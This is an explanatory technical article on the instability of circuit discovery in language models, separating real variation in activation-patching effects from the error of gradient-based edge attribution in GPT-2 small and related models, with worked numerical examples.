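# Instability in circuit discovery: separating real variation in causal effects from the error of gradient-based attribution

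## How a circuit is found and how its stability is measured

Circuit discovery is a group of methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Most of this work is on language models, very often OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019). The model consists of attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. Each component passes its output to all later ones, and each of these connections is called an edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Only a small share of them should matter for any one behaviour, and those edges are the circuit.

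The circuit a researcher finds depends partly on which example sentences they used, although it is supposed to describe only the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) redrew their examples 100 times at random from the same pool and reran the same method on the same model. Averaged over their models and tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the edges found in either. In the paper's plain-language summary, they warn that two researchers with the same model and the same task could easily come to completely different conclusions. That seems too strong for an average overlap of more than half, although changing the method's settings sometimes left almost no overlap. Still, someone who publishes one circuit from one set of examples can't tell which of its edges would be missing with another set.

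Instability has two obvious possible causes. An edge's true effect may be large for some sentences and almost zero for others. The estimate of that effect may also be wrong by an amount that changes from sentence to sentence, because most methods in use estimate the effect from gradients instead of measuring it. Telling these causes apart requires knowing exactly what the measurement is.

### One prompt pair, step by step

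The standard example is a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It computes a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", therefore measures how strongly the model favors the correct name. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

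Every clean prompt needs a corrupted version that changes the one detail the answer depends on. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, "Sally", so that Sally gives the drink. Mary and John are then about equally good answers, and the logit difference falls to roughly zero.

The researcher first runs the model normally on each prompt and stores every component's output. The next step is activation patching, which can be illustrated with the edge from head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) to the model's final output. Wang and colleagues identified this head as one of three that copy the right name into the answer. The researcher runs the clean prompt again, changing only what the final output receives from head 9.9, which is now the vector this head produced on the Sally prompt. This is possible because a component's input is the sum of the earlier components' outputs, so the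 researcher can replace one term and leave the others alone. If the logit difference was 3.5 in the clean run and is 3.1 with the patch (illustrative numbers), the effect of this edge on this pair of prompts is −0.4.

Some edges have scores of the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues also found two heads that lower the correct name's logit, so patching them raises the logit difference. These heads are as much a part of how the model does the task as the helpful ones, so Hanna and colleagues select edges by the absolute value of their scores.

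The researcher repeats the patch for every edge and every prompt pair, averages each edge's effects over the pairs, and uses these averages to choose which edges to keep. The simplest rule keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages, or all edges above some threshold. Hanna and colleagues prefer a greedy search because its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than those from plain ranking. They then remove any component that receives nothing through the circuit or passes nothing on, along with its edges.

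That leaves the test. The researcher runs the clean prompts once more, with every edge outside the circuit set to its corrupted value. If $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for one outside it, component $v$ receives

$$\sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. A good circuit still prefers Mary about as firmly as the full model does.

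The scores come from corrupting one edge at a time in an otherwise intact model, but the test corrupts nearly all of the edges at once, so the two can disagree. A component can look unimportant because it has a backup. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-copying heads together, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated. Single-edge scores have this limit even when measured perfectly, so more samples would not remove it.

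### The exact effect and the population effect

Write $x$ for the clean prompt, $x'$ for the corrupted prompt and $Y$ for the metric, here the logit difference. The exact effect of edge $e$ on one input pair is

$$S_e(x, x') = Y\big(x;\; z_e \leftarrow z_e(x')\big) - Y(x),$$

the metric with the edge patched minus the metric in the clean run. Méloux and colleagues use this sign. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, subtract the other way round, so that a helpful edge gets a positive number. Anyone comparing results across papers should check this first. A different experiment, which puts the clean value of an edge into a run on the corrupted prompt, is easy to confuse with a mere change of sign. Because the model is not linear, it need not give the same number with the sign reversed.

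The exact effect has no statistical error, which is unusual for a causal effect. In a drug trial, a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody can observe what the same patient would have done in the other case. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that this problem does not arise for a language model, because one can observe its output under any intervention. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. When an edge is patched, the weights likewise stay fixed and both runs are deterministic (up to rounding in the hardware), so the difference between their outputs is the exact effect for that pair.

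But nobody wants a circuit for one sentence. The target is the population effect, the mean of the exact effect over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of input pairs:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[S_e(x, x')\big].$$

A single pair isn't enough to determine the population effect $\mu_e$, and the distribution is far too large to test every pair, since Wang's generator fills 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Researchers therefore draw $n$ pairs and average their effects to estimate $\mu_e$. If the exact effect has standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across pairs, the average of $n$ independent pairs differs from $\mu_e$ by about $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$. This statistical error is present even if every measurement is perfect.

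Researchers also choose the distribution of prompts. For the Mary-and-John task, they usually use whatever the generator produces, which covers only a small part of English. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence in the middle of the prompt that mentions Mary a second time, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. A population effect depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts, and Méloux and colleagues stress that the way one constructs the corrupted prompt is part of that distribution.

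### From manual patching to gradients

These measurements are based on causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Mueller and colleagues trace its central quantities to papers by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. Wang and colleagues then found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small by patching manually, working backward from the output. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output, removes one incoming edge at a time, and makes the removal permanent if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold.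 On one task it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68.

According to Méloux and colleagues, computing exact effects takes two forward passes per edge and per pair. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs, that comes to about 65 million passes. To reduce this computation, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the patching with a gradient estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. A year later, Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. Circuit discovery now mostly uses estimates because they are faster, so a circuit can be unstable because of estimation error as well as real variation in the causal effects.

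### Three tasks and a handful of measures

Most of the evidence on stability comes from three tasks. Indirect object identification (IOI) is the Mary-and-John task. In subject-verb agreement (SVA), the model continues a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" and must choose "are" over "is". The corrupted prompt has "key" instead of "keys". In Greater-Than, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" so that the second year is later. The corrupted prompt has a start year ending in 01, which removes the constraint. The Greater-Than metric is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. For SVA, Hanna and colleagues use a probability difference and Méloux and colleagues use a logit difference, so their SVA effect sizes are not comparable.

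Describing the spread of an edge's effect requires the mean and the standard deviation, and often the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. An edge with effects of −0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.6 on four pairs has a mean of −0.4, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a CV of 0.5. An edge with effects of −0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 has the same standard deviation, but its mean is −0.1, so its CV is 2. If these figures held in a sample of 100 pairs, the average would typically be off by 5% for the first edge and 20% for the second. The drawback of the CV is that it becomes large whenever the mean is close to zero. Most of the 32,491 edges have almost no effect on a given task, so a high CV may belong to an edge that no sensible rule would select anyway.

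The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges found in either. Two circuits of 20 edges with 15 in common have 25 different edges between them, so the index is 15/25, or 0.6, even though each shares 75% of its edges with the other. The index is hard to interpret without the sizes of the circuits, because the same change lowers it more in a small circuit than in a large one. Replacing one edge in a circuit of 100 gives an index of 0.98, while replacing one in a circuit of five gives 0.67. Méloux and colleagues report an index of 1.00 for SVA in GPT-2 small, where nearly all the variants of the method they tried picked a circuit of a single edge. The index also counts all edges equally, so it doesn't show whether a circuit has lost its most important edge or its least important.

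The bootstrap produces the circuits that the index compares. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and repeats the whole analysis on it. Each new dataset contains some of the original pairs more than once and leaves out a bit over a third of them. With 100 such datasets, the analysis yields 4,950 pairs of circuits, and the main figure usually reported is the average Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits.

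Whether a circuit does the job is a separate matter. Hanna and colleagues measure faithfulness as

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $m$ is the average metric of the circuit, $b$ that of the full model on clean prompts and $b'$ that of the full model on corrupted prompts. If the full model scores 3.5 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.8. Wang and colleagues look at the plain gap between circuit and model instead. Theirs was 0.46 out of 3.56, which means that the 26 heads recovered 87% of the performance. Méloux and colleagues use circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Here lower is better. Because it goes input by input, it also catches a circuit that gets the average right while being wrong about the individual sentences.

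Faithful circuits can still be unstable. Wang and colleagues describe a toy model with two identical, separate subcircuits, either of which is enough to do the task. Circuit discovery could find the first subcircuit on one sample and the second on another. Both would pass the faithfulness test, but their Jaccard index would be zero.

### Where instability can enter

The reported circuit can change at four steps: sampling the input pairs, estimating the effects, aggregating them, and selecting the edges.

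The method of aggregating an edge's effects across pairs can change whether the edge enters the circuit. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.4 on half the pairs and −0.4 on the other half. Averaging first and then taking the absolute value gives the edge a score of 0, so it drops out of the circuit. Syed and colleagues average the absolute values, which gives it a score of 0.4, so it may well be included. Using the median instead of the mean changes the ranking of edges again.

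Selection can magnify small differences. If the rule keeps 20 edges, and the edges ranked 20th and 21st have almost the same average, a tiny shift in the data can swap one for the other. Exact patching doesn't remove the problem, as Conmy and colleagues note that the order in which ACDC went through the edges affected the result in one of their experiments.

Méloux and colleagues argue that any method for finding sparse circuits has to aggregate over a finite dataset and then apply a discrete rule, and that small fluctuations grow into structural differences in the process. That seems right. With the rules held fixed, the fluctuations come from two sources, the sampling of the pairs and the estimation of the effects. The exact effect differs from pair to pair, and its variance across pairs is the intrinsic variance. The gradient estimate differs from the exact effect by the attribution error,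 which also varies across pairs. The bootstrap can't separate the two sources by itself, because every new draw changes both the exact effects in the sample and the errors. A low Jaccard index is therefore equally compatible with a model whose edges really vary in their effects and with a bad estimator.

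## Measuring how much a component's exact effect varies between inputs

To measure only the real variation, a researcher patches each edge on many input pairs instead of using gradient estimates, then measures how much the edge's effect varies between pairs. Patching gives the exact effect for each pair, so all of this variation is intrinsic variance.

### Setting up the measurement

The size of the spread depends on how the researcher patches, so the setup has to stay the same for every edge and every pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four things to choose: the clean input, the corrupted input, the place in the model and the metric. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) divides the patching itself into six choices, including the patch's direction, the value it inserts and the word positions it covers. It compares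 seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same six choices.

The choice of metric alone can make an edge's effect vary between prompts. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and patching an edge always lowers the logit difference by 0.4. If the clean logit difference is 1, the patch lowers the probability difference from 0.46 to 0.29. If the clean logit difference is 5, the probability difference only falls from 0.987 to 0.980, because one word's probability is close to 1 with or without the patch. Over these two prompts, the CV of the edge's effect is 0 in logits and 0.93 in probabilities.

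Direction matters too. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish noising, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run, from denoising, which puts a clean value into a corrupted run. Noising tests whether the model needs a component, and denoising tests whether the component is enough. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising one of them restores the whole behaviour. The exact effect defined above is a noising effect. (Some authors flip its sign, as in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but that has no influence on the spread.)

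The last choice is how to make corrupted prompts. For the Mary-and-John task, one can replace only the giver's name or fill the same template with three new names. Miller and colleagues give "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" as an example of the second method.

The researcher then patches every edge on every pair and records the signed effects in a table with a row for each edge and a column for each pair. Selecting a circuit usually requires only the row averages, but the full table is worth keeping because it contains information that the averages lose. Each row shows how much one edge's effect varies, and each column shows whether a particular prompt produces weak effects everywhere. For GPT-2 small and 100 pairs, the whole table takes up about 13 megabytes.

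### What it costs, and how to pay less

According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), patching every edge scales poorly even for GPT-2 small, because there are so many edges. Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 heads and an MLP layer, and every head has three separate inputs (its query, key and value) that each receive the output of every component in earlier layers. Together with the inputs to the MLP layers and the final output, this gives 32,491 edges. Patching them all for 100 pairs takes 3,249,100 patched runs, plus 200 ordinary ones. The formula in Méloux and colleagues gives twice as many because it counts two runs per edge, but one stored clean run per pair is enough.

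If the hardware processes 1,000 short prompts a second (an assumed figure), 3.2 million runs take 54 minutes. That is slow compared with a gradient estimate, but feasible. Larger models take much longer, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Counted the same way, a model with 16 layers of 32 heads, such as Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, has about 387,000 edges. Each run also takes around ten times as much computation, so the same measurement would take four or five days.

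If patching every edge would take too much compute, researchers can patch a sample instead. Most edges have almost no effect on any given task, so a better design than a purely random sample might take the 300 edges with the largest gradient estimates and another 300 at random from the rest. On 100 pairs, this needs 60,000 patched runs, less than 2% of the number needed to patch every edge. The random 300 can reveal important edges that the gradient estimate wrongly puts near zero, but they may miss many of them. Even if none of the random 300 matters, up to 1% of the remaining edges still could (at 95% confidence), which is more than 300 edges.

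Using fewer pairs instead makes the measured spread less reliable. If an edge's effects are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 100 pairs is typically off by 7%, and one from 20 pairs by 16%. The error is larger if a few rare prompts have extreme effects.

### The exact effects in GPT-2 small

Méloux and colleagues did the exact measurement on GPT-2 small. They computed the effect of each edge on each input pair, and then the mean and standard deviation of each edge across pairs. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean, which is a CV of about 0.5. (EAP's scores for the same model spread more widely relative to their means.)

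The paper is inconsistent about which task it used for this experiment. The main text limits the experiment to IOI because of the compute required, but the caption of the results figure names Greater-Than. An appendix has a matching figure for IOI, and the limitations section names both tasks, so the sentence in the main text is probably incomplete. The limitations section also confirms that the paper measures no larger model exactly. Its evidence that effects also vary in the Llama models therefore comes from gradient estimates, which have their own errors.

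The two tasks also use different metrics, a logit difference for IOI and a probability difference for Greater-Than, so similar CVs would not mean that the underlying effects vary equally. "Often close to half" is a loose summary, and the paper reports neither a median over edges nor the number of pairs in this experiment.

Méloux and colleagues call the causal effect of a component "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property" in their abstract. An effect with a CV of 0.5 seems more stable than that. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, an edge with this CV and a mean of −0.4 has an effect between −0.8 and 0 on about 95% of pairs, and a positive effect on only about 2%. The variation matters most when studying one prompt at a time or choosing between two edges with nearly equal average effects.

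### Why an exact effect varies

The simplest reason an edge's effect varies between inputs is that the model favors the correct answer more strongly on some prompts than on others. If the logit difference falls by 5 between the clean and the corrupted prompt in one pair, and by only 1 in another, the edges that produce the drop generally have smaller effects in the second pair. The effects in a whole column of the table are then large or small together.

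An edge can also help on some prompts and hurt on others. The IOI generator varies whether the correct name comes first or second. If a head always favours the first name, patching its edge to the output lowers the logit difference when the first name is correct and raises it when the second is. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the mean effect is close to zero, even though the head does the same thing every time. A histogram of the edge's row would show two peaks, and the researcher could then look for the property of the prompts that separates them. In the extreme case, the model uses entirely different circuits for different templates.

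Other components may compensate for the patched one. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that a model can often do without an individual edge because the computation has redundant or compensating routes. If this happens to the same degree on every pair, it makes the effect smaller without making it more variable. But suppose that removing an edge has an effect of 0.4 on half the pairs and only 0.1 on the other half, where a backup head makes up for most of the loss. The mean effect is then 0.25 and the CV is 0.6, although the edge may carry the same information in both cases. One can test for this by patching the edge and the suspected backup together and checking whether the spread shrinks. Méloux and colleagues did not do this, so it's unclear how much of their CV comes from compensation.

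Finally, the effect depends on the corrupted partner. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson point out that replacing a component's output both deletes information about the clean prompt and inserts information about a different one. Only the insertion, which they call spoofing, varies with the partner. If the three new names in an IOI partner include "John", for example, the patch may push the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing the push towards "Mary".

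Their measurements on IOI in GPT-2 small suggest that spoofing can be large. They looked for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. For the median head or MLP layer, this constant did only 17.7% as much damage as inserting the component's output on a randomly chosen IOI prompt. They argue that spoofing causes the remaining 82%. When the inserted output came from a partner with the same sentence and new names, the constant did 88.9% as much damage, so spoofing seems to be a much smaller problem with matched partners. These are average losses for whole components, and they don't show how much the effect of a single edge varies from partner to partner.

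### Separating clean prompts from their partners

Measuring that variation requires several partners for each clean prompt. The law of total variance then splits the intrinsic variance of an edge into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S_e) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[S_e \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between clean prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big(\operatorname{Var}[S_e \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between partners}}.$$

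The first part is how much the effect, averaged over all possible partners of each clean prompt $x$, varies between clean prompts. The second is how much the effect varies between partners of the same clean prompt, averaged over clean prompts.

To separate variation between clean prompts from variation between partners, the researcher patches the edge with $k$ partners for each clean prompt. The average variance within a clean prompt, $W$, estimates the variance between partners. The variance of the prompt averages, $B$, slightly overestimates the variance between clean prompts, because each average covers only $k$ partners and so still contains some partner variation. Subtracting $W/k$ from $B$ corrects for this.

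For example, suppose an edge has a mean effect of −0.5, and four partners per prompt give $W = 0.04$ and $B = 0.03$. The part between clean prompts is $0.03 - 0.04/4 = 0.02$, and the total is 0.06. This edge has a CV of 0.49, much like the edges in GPT-2 small, but two thirds of its variance comes from the choice of partners. A better rule for making corrupted prompts could remove much of that, while no such rule would remove the other third. (With few prompts, the estimate for the first part can come out negative, and the usual convention is to treat it as zero.)

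For a fixed number of patched runs, adding prompts makes the average more precise than adding partners per prompt. With 200 runs, the variance of this edge's average would be 0.0003 for 200 prompts with one partner each, and 0.0006 for 50 prompts with four partners each. But one partner per prompt isn't enough to separate the variation between prompts from the variation between partners for the same prompt. Using two partners for a subset of the prompts is probably a sensible compromise.

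The split matters for IOI because the replacement names are random. In Greater-Than, each clean prompt has exactly one partner, the same prompt with its start year changed to end in 01, so the second part is zero. All the spread Méloux and colleagues found on Greater-Than must therefore come from the clean prompts. They report only the total spread for IOI.

### Dividing by the total behaviour

Since some prompts produce a weaker behaviour than others, it seems natural to divide an edge's effect on each prompt by the size of the behaviour on that prompt. If an edge's effects are −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 on prompts where the total behaviour is 2, 4 and 6, its CV is 0.41, but it accounts for exactly 10% of the behaviour every time. Normalising removes all the variation in this example, because the edge's effect varies only with how strongly the model does the task.

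Normalised patching scores are hard to interpret when the total they are divided by is close to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* restricts their usual interpretation to cases where this denominator is positive and not too small. Individual prompts often don't meet that condition. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference when the comparison uses averages over many prompts. Miller and colleagues also calculated the recovered share for each prompt. Few prompts were close to 100%, and some were above 10,000%.

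How well a circuit fits can vary enormously between prompts even when its scores are not averaged across them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) showed this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* by finding a separate circuit of the same size for every prompt, which rules out any influence from other prompts. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and 1, so zero is perfect. Calculating it for a single pair of prompts requires dividing by the total behaviour, which is the full model's metric on the clean prompt minus its metric on the corrupted one. For one SVA prompt in GPT-2 small, sample 78, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit but rose to about 80 as they added more edges.

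The unfaithfulness can reach 80 only because the full model barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one. The metric is a difference of probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit and the model can differ by at most 2 on the clean prompt. An unfaithfulness of 80 therefore requires the model's total behaviour on this pair to be 0.025 or less. The good score at 31 edges was probably a coincidence. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit can happen to agree with the model on a single input while computing something quite different in general.

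They replace the score at each circuit size with the worst score at that size or any larger one, because single-prompt scores fluctuate so much. They then use rank correlations, which measure whether two quantities tend to rise together. Unfaithfulness correlates negatively with the size of the total behaviour, so the worst scores come mostly from prompts with almost no behaviour. The unnormalised gap between circuit and model correlates positively with the size of the behaviour, so the circuits for the worst-scoring prompts are usually among the closest to the model in absolute terms.

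A small denominator is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues find that the contributions of important edges shrink much more than those of minor edges, which they call selective contribution scaling. If every edge's contribution shrank in proportion to the total, a circuit of a given size would capture the same share on every prompt, and unfaithfulness would stay the same. Suppose 20 main edges score 0.1 each on a strong prompt, and 1,000 minor edges score 0.001 each. A circuit of the 20 main edges captures 67% of the summed scores. If the main edges drop to 0.01 each on a weak prompt while the minor ones stay the same, that circuit captures only 17%.

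The correlations support each step of this explanation. Prompts with a smaller total behaviour have their scores spread over more edges, circuits on those prompts capture a smaller share of the summed scores, and a smaller share correlates with higher unfaithfulness. The pattern mostly holds across IOI, SVA and Greater-Than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, although many of the correlations are not statistically significant. In Greater-Than, however, the plain gap first rises with the total behaviour and then falls, and the positive correlation appears only without the prompts in the top 30% of the range.

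The scores in this analysis come from CEAP, the paper's own gradient-based method, so they are only indirect evidence about exact effects. If exact effects behave the same way, the important edges would have a larger share of the total on strong prompts than on weak ones, so dividing by the total wouldn't make the effects constant across prompts.

Wu and colleagues consider the variation in unfaithfulness between prompts largely benign, which is convincing for the extreme values. However, the unnormalised gap tends to be largest where the behaviour is strongest, which is a concern because those are the prompts people usually want to explain. Normalising hides this pattern because it divides a large gap by a large total.

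The result also depends heavily on how one averages over prompts. Suppose the total behaviour is 3 on nine prompts and the circuit reproduces 2.7 of it each time. On a tenth prompt the total is 0.1 and the circuit gives 1.1. Averaging the ten unfaithfulness scores gives 1.09, which makes the circuit look useless because the tenth prompt dominates the average. Dividing the circuit's summed behaviour by the model's gives a faithfulness of 0.94, or an unfaithfulness of 0.06. Wu and colleagues recommend this second method because it gives little weight to prompts with little behaviour. However, it lets overshooting on one prompt cancel undershooting on another, as happens here. Summing the absolute gaps before dividing avoids both problems and gives an unfaithfulness of 0.14.

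To account for the total behaviour without dividing by it, a researcher can fit a straight line to a single edge's effects against the total behaviour of each pair. The variance around the line is the part not explained by differences in total behaviour, and pairs with a total near zero don't distort it disproportionately.

### When the mean is near zero

The CV has the same weakness as unfaithfulness, because its denominator can also be close to zero. If an edge's true mean is exactly zero, its sample mean differs from zero only by chance and tends to shrink as the sample grows, so more data makes the CV larger without making it more accurate. The CV of such an edge would typically be around 15 with 100 pairs and around 47 with 1,000.

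A high CV also fails to distinguish edges with negligible effects from edges with large ones. An edge with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01 logits has a CV of 10, and so does an edge with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5. On a task where the total logit difference is about 3.5, the first edge has a negligible effect, while the second can shift the answer considerably on individual prompts. Taking absolute values first would only hide the problem, because normally distributed effects centred on zero would then have a CV of only 0.76. It is better to report the mean and standard deviation separately, in the metric's units and alongside the average total behaviour, and to use the CV only for edges whose mean is clearly different from zero.

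## Comparing gradient estimates with exact effects

To measure the error of gradient estimates, a researcher computes them for the same edges and prompt pairs as the exact effects.

### From a patch to a gradient

The derivation of EAP starts with a partial patch. Let $\delta = z_e(x') - z_e(x)$ be the difference between the vector that edge $e$ carries on the corrupted prompt and the one it carries on the clean prompt. Let $f(t)$ be the metric when the edge carries $z_e(x) + t\delta$ in an otherwise clean run. At $t = 0$ nothing has changed, and at $t = 1$ the patch is complete, so the exact effect is $f(1) - f(0)$. A Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

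$$S_e = f(1) - f(0) = f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0) + R,$$

where $R$ is the remainder. EAP keeps the first term and drops the rest. By the chain rule, that first term is the dot product of $\delta$ with the gradient of the metric:

$$\hat{S}_e(x, x') = \delta^\top \nabla_{z_e} Y(x).$$

EAP uses the slope of the metric at the clean prompt as if it were constant all the way to the corrupted value.

Méloux and colleagues describe EAP with the clean activation minus the corrupted one, which gives it the opposite sign from their exact effect. Subtracting the estimate from the exact effect without first aligning the signs makes a perfectly accurate estimate appear wrong by twice the effect.

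The two forward passes run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, as patching also does at the start. Subtracting their stored outputs gives $\delta$ for every edge. The backward pass computes the gradient of the clean run's metric with respect to each component's input. Syed and colleagues show in an appendix that one backward pass is enough, because a component's input is the sum of the outputs it receives. A small change to any incoming edge changes that sum by the same amount, so all the edges into one input share the same gradient.

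In GPT-2 small, 157 sources (the heads, the MLP layers and the model's input) feed 445 separate inputs through 32,491 edges. Each edge's score is the dot product of its source's difference and its input's gradient. Scoring every edge on 100 pairs takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes, whereas patching each edge separately would take more than 3.2 million runs.

### The terms that EAP leaves out

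The attribution error is everything after the first term of the expansion:

$$S_e - \hat{S}_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + R.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the edge's vector changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the size of $R$ is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the path. Halving the patch would halve the estimate, reduce the second-order term to a quarter, and reduce the bound on $R$ to an eighth. EAP is therefore most accurate for small patches. But researchers can't set the patch size directly, because it depends on how differently the model processes the two prompts.

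Conmy and colleagues recommended the KL divergence as a metric for ACDC. It measures how far the patched run's predictions are from the clean run's. It is zero without a patch and never negative, so the clean run is always at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. With this metric, EAP would give every edge a score of zero, and the attribution error from the dropped terms would equal the whole exact effect. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using metrics such as the logit difference.

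With ordinary metrics, the size of the errors varies widely across models and tasks. Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, using attention heads and MLP neurons instead of edges. For each combination, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest exact effects, then divided it by the range of the exact effects. The results ran from 7% to 69%. For GPT-2 small on IOI the result was 18%, but the estimate for head 4.11, which had the seventh-largest exact effect, was 4.4 times too small and put the head in 27th place. Errors for single edges may be smaller, since changing an edge alters the input to only one other component.

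### An error that depends on the input

EAP returns the same number every time for a given pair of prompts, apart from rounding, so repeating the calculation can't average the error away. Méloux and colleagues call this error "approximation noise", which is misleading if it suggests randomness. The error varies only when the prompts change, because each new pair has a new patch and a new gradient.

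For example, suppose the model chooses between two words, and the metric is the probability of the correct one. This probability is the sigmoid of the logit difference $s$, or $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Patching an edge lowers $s$ from 4 to −2 on one prompt and from 1 to −2 on another.

| Change in $s$ | Slope at the start | Exact effect | Gradient estimate | Attribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to −2 | 0.018 | −0.863 | −0.106 | −0.757 |
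| 1 to −2 | 0.197 | −0.612 | −0.590 | −0.022 |

The estimate is nearly right for the second prompt but misses almost 90% of the effect on the first. At a logit difference of 4, the correct word has a probability of 98%, and the sigmoid is almost flat. The probability only falls steeply later in the patch, where integrated gradients evaluates the gradient but EAP doesn't. *Beyond Patching* describes this as a known failure of EAP, which underestimates even important edges when the metric is flat at the clean input.

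Across the two prompts, the exact effects have a mean of −0.737 and a CV of 0.17. The estimates have a mean of −0.348, less than half as large, and a CV of 0.70. The prompt where the edge matters more also gets the estimate that is smaller in magnitude. The average attribution error of −0.389 is systematic, so adding thousands of prompts like these two would not reduce it.

With the logit difference as the metric, the estimates would be −6 and −3, which is exactly right, because nothing nonlinear would lie between the edge and the metric. In real models, attention, MLP layers and normalisation can lie in between, but an edge that goes straight to the final output, such as the one from head 9.9, passes only through the last normalisation step. EAP should therefore be quite accurate for these edges when the metric is a logit difference, and less accurate for edges in early layers.

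### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two common reasons why gradient-based attribution gives an important component a score close to zero.

The first reason is saturated attention. An attention head scores each word so far by comparing its query with that word's key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one word's score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1, and small changes to the query or the key barely affect it, so the gradient is almost zero. But a patch makes a much larger change. It may bring in a query that matches a different word, which moves nearly all of the attention. When the patch changes only one key, the weight on that word is exactly a sigmoid of its score, as in the example above. Switching to the logit difference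 doesn't help, because this sigmoid is in the middle of the network.

Kramár and colleagues tested this with a prompt where the model has to name the country Barcelona is in, and a corrupted version that replaces Barcelona with Beijing. In Pythia-12B, many of the important components that the gradient missed were queries and keys, and patching many of these changed the attention weights a lot. They then recomputed the attention weights exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the network. This method missed far fewer components, which is good evidence that saturation was the cause.

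Cancellation works differently. A component can affect the output directly and also through later components, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is −1.00 and the indirect effect is +0.90, so the total is −0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but makes the indirect effect 10% too large, the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of the true value. If it makes the indirect effect 10% too small, the total is −0.19, nearly twice the true value. A modest error on one route thus becomes a huge relative error in the total. (Zhang and Wang also attribute most of the error they measured to the response of later layers.)

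There is less evidence for cancellation. Kramár and colleagues developed a correction for it and looked at the three MLP neurons whose estimates it improved most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect routes must have cancelled most of it. The median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its low score. Perhaps two indirect routes cancelled each other instead.

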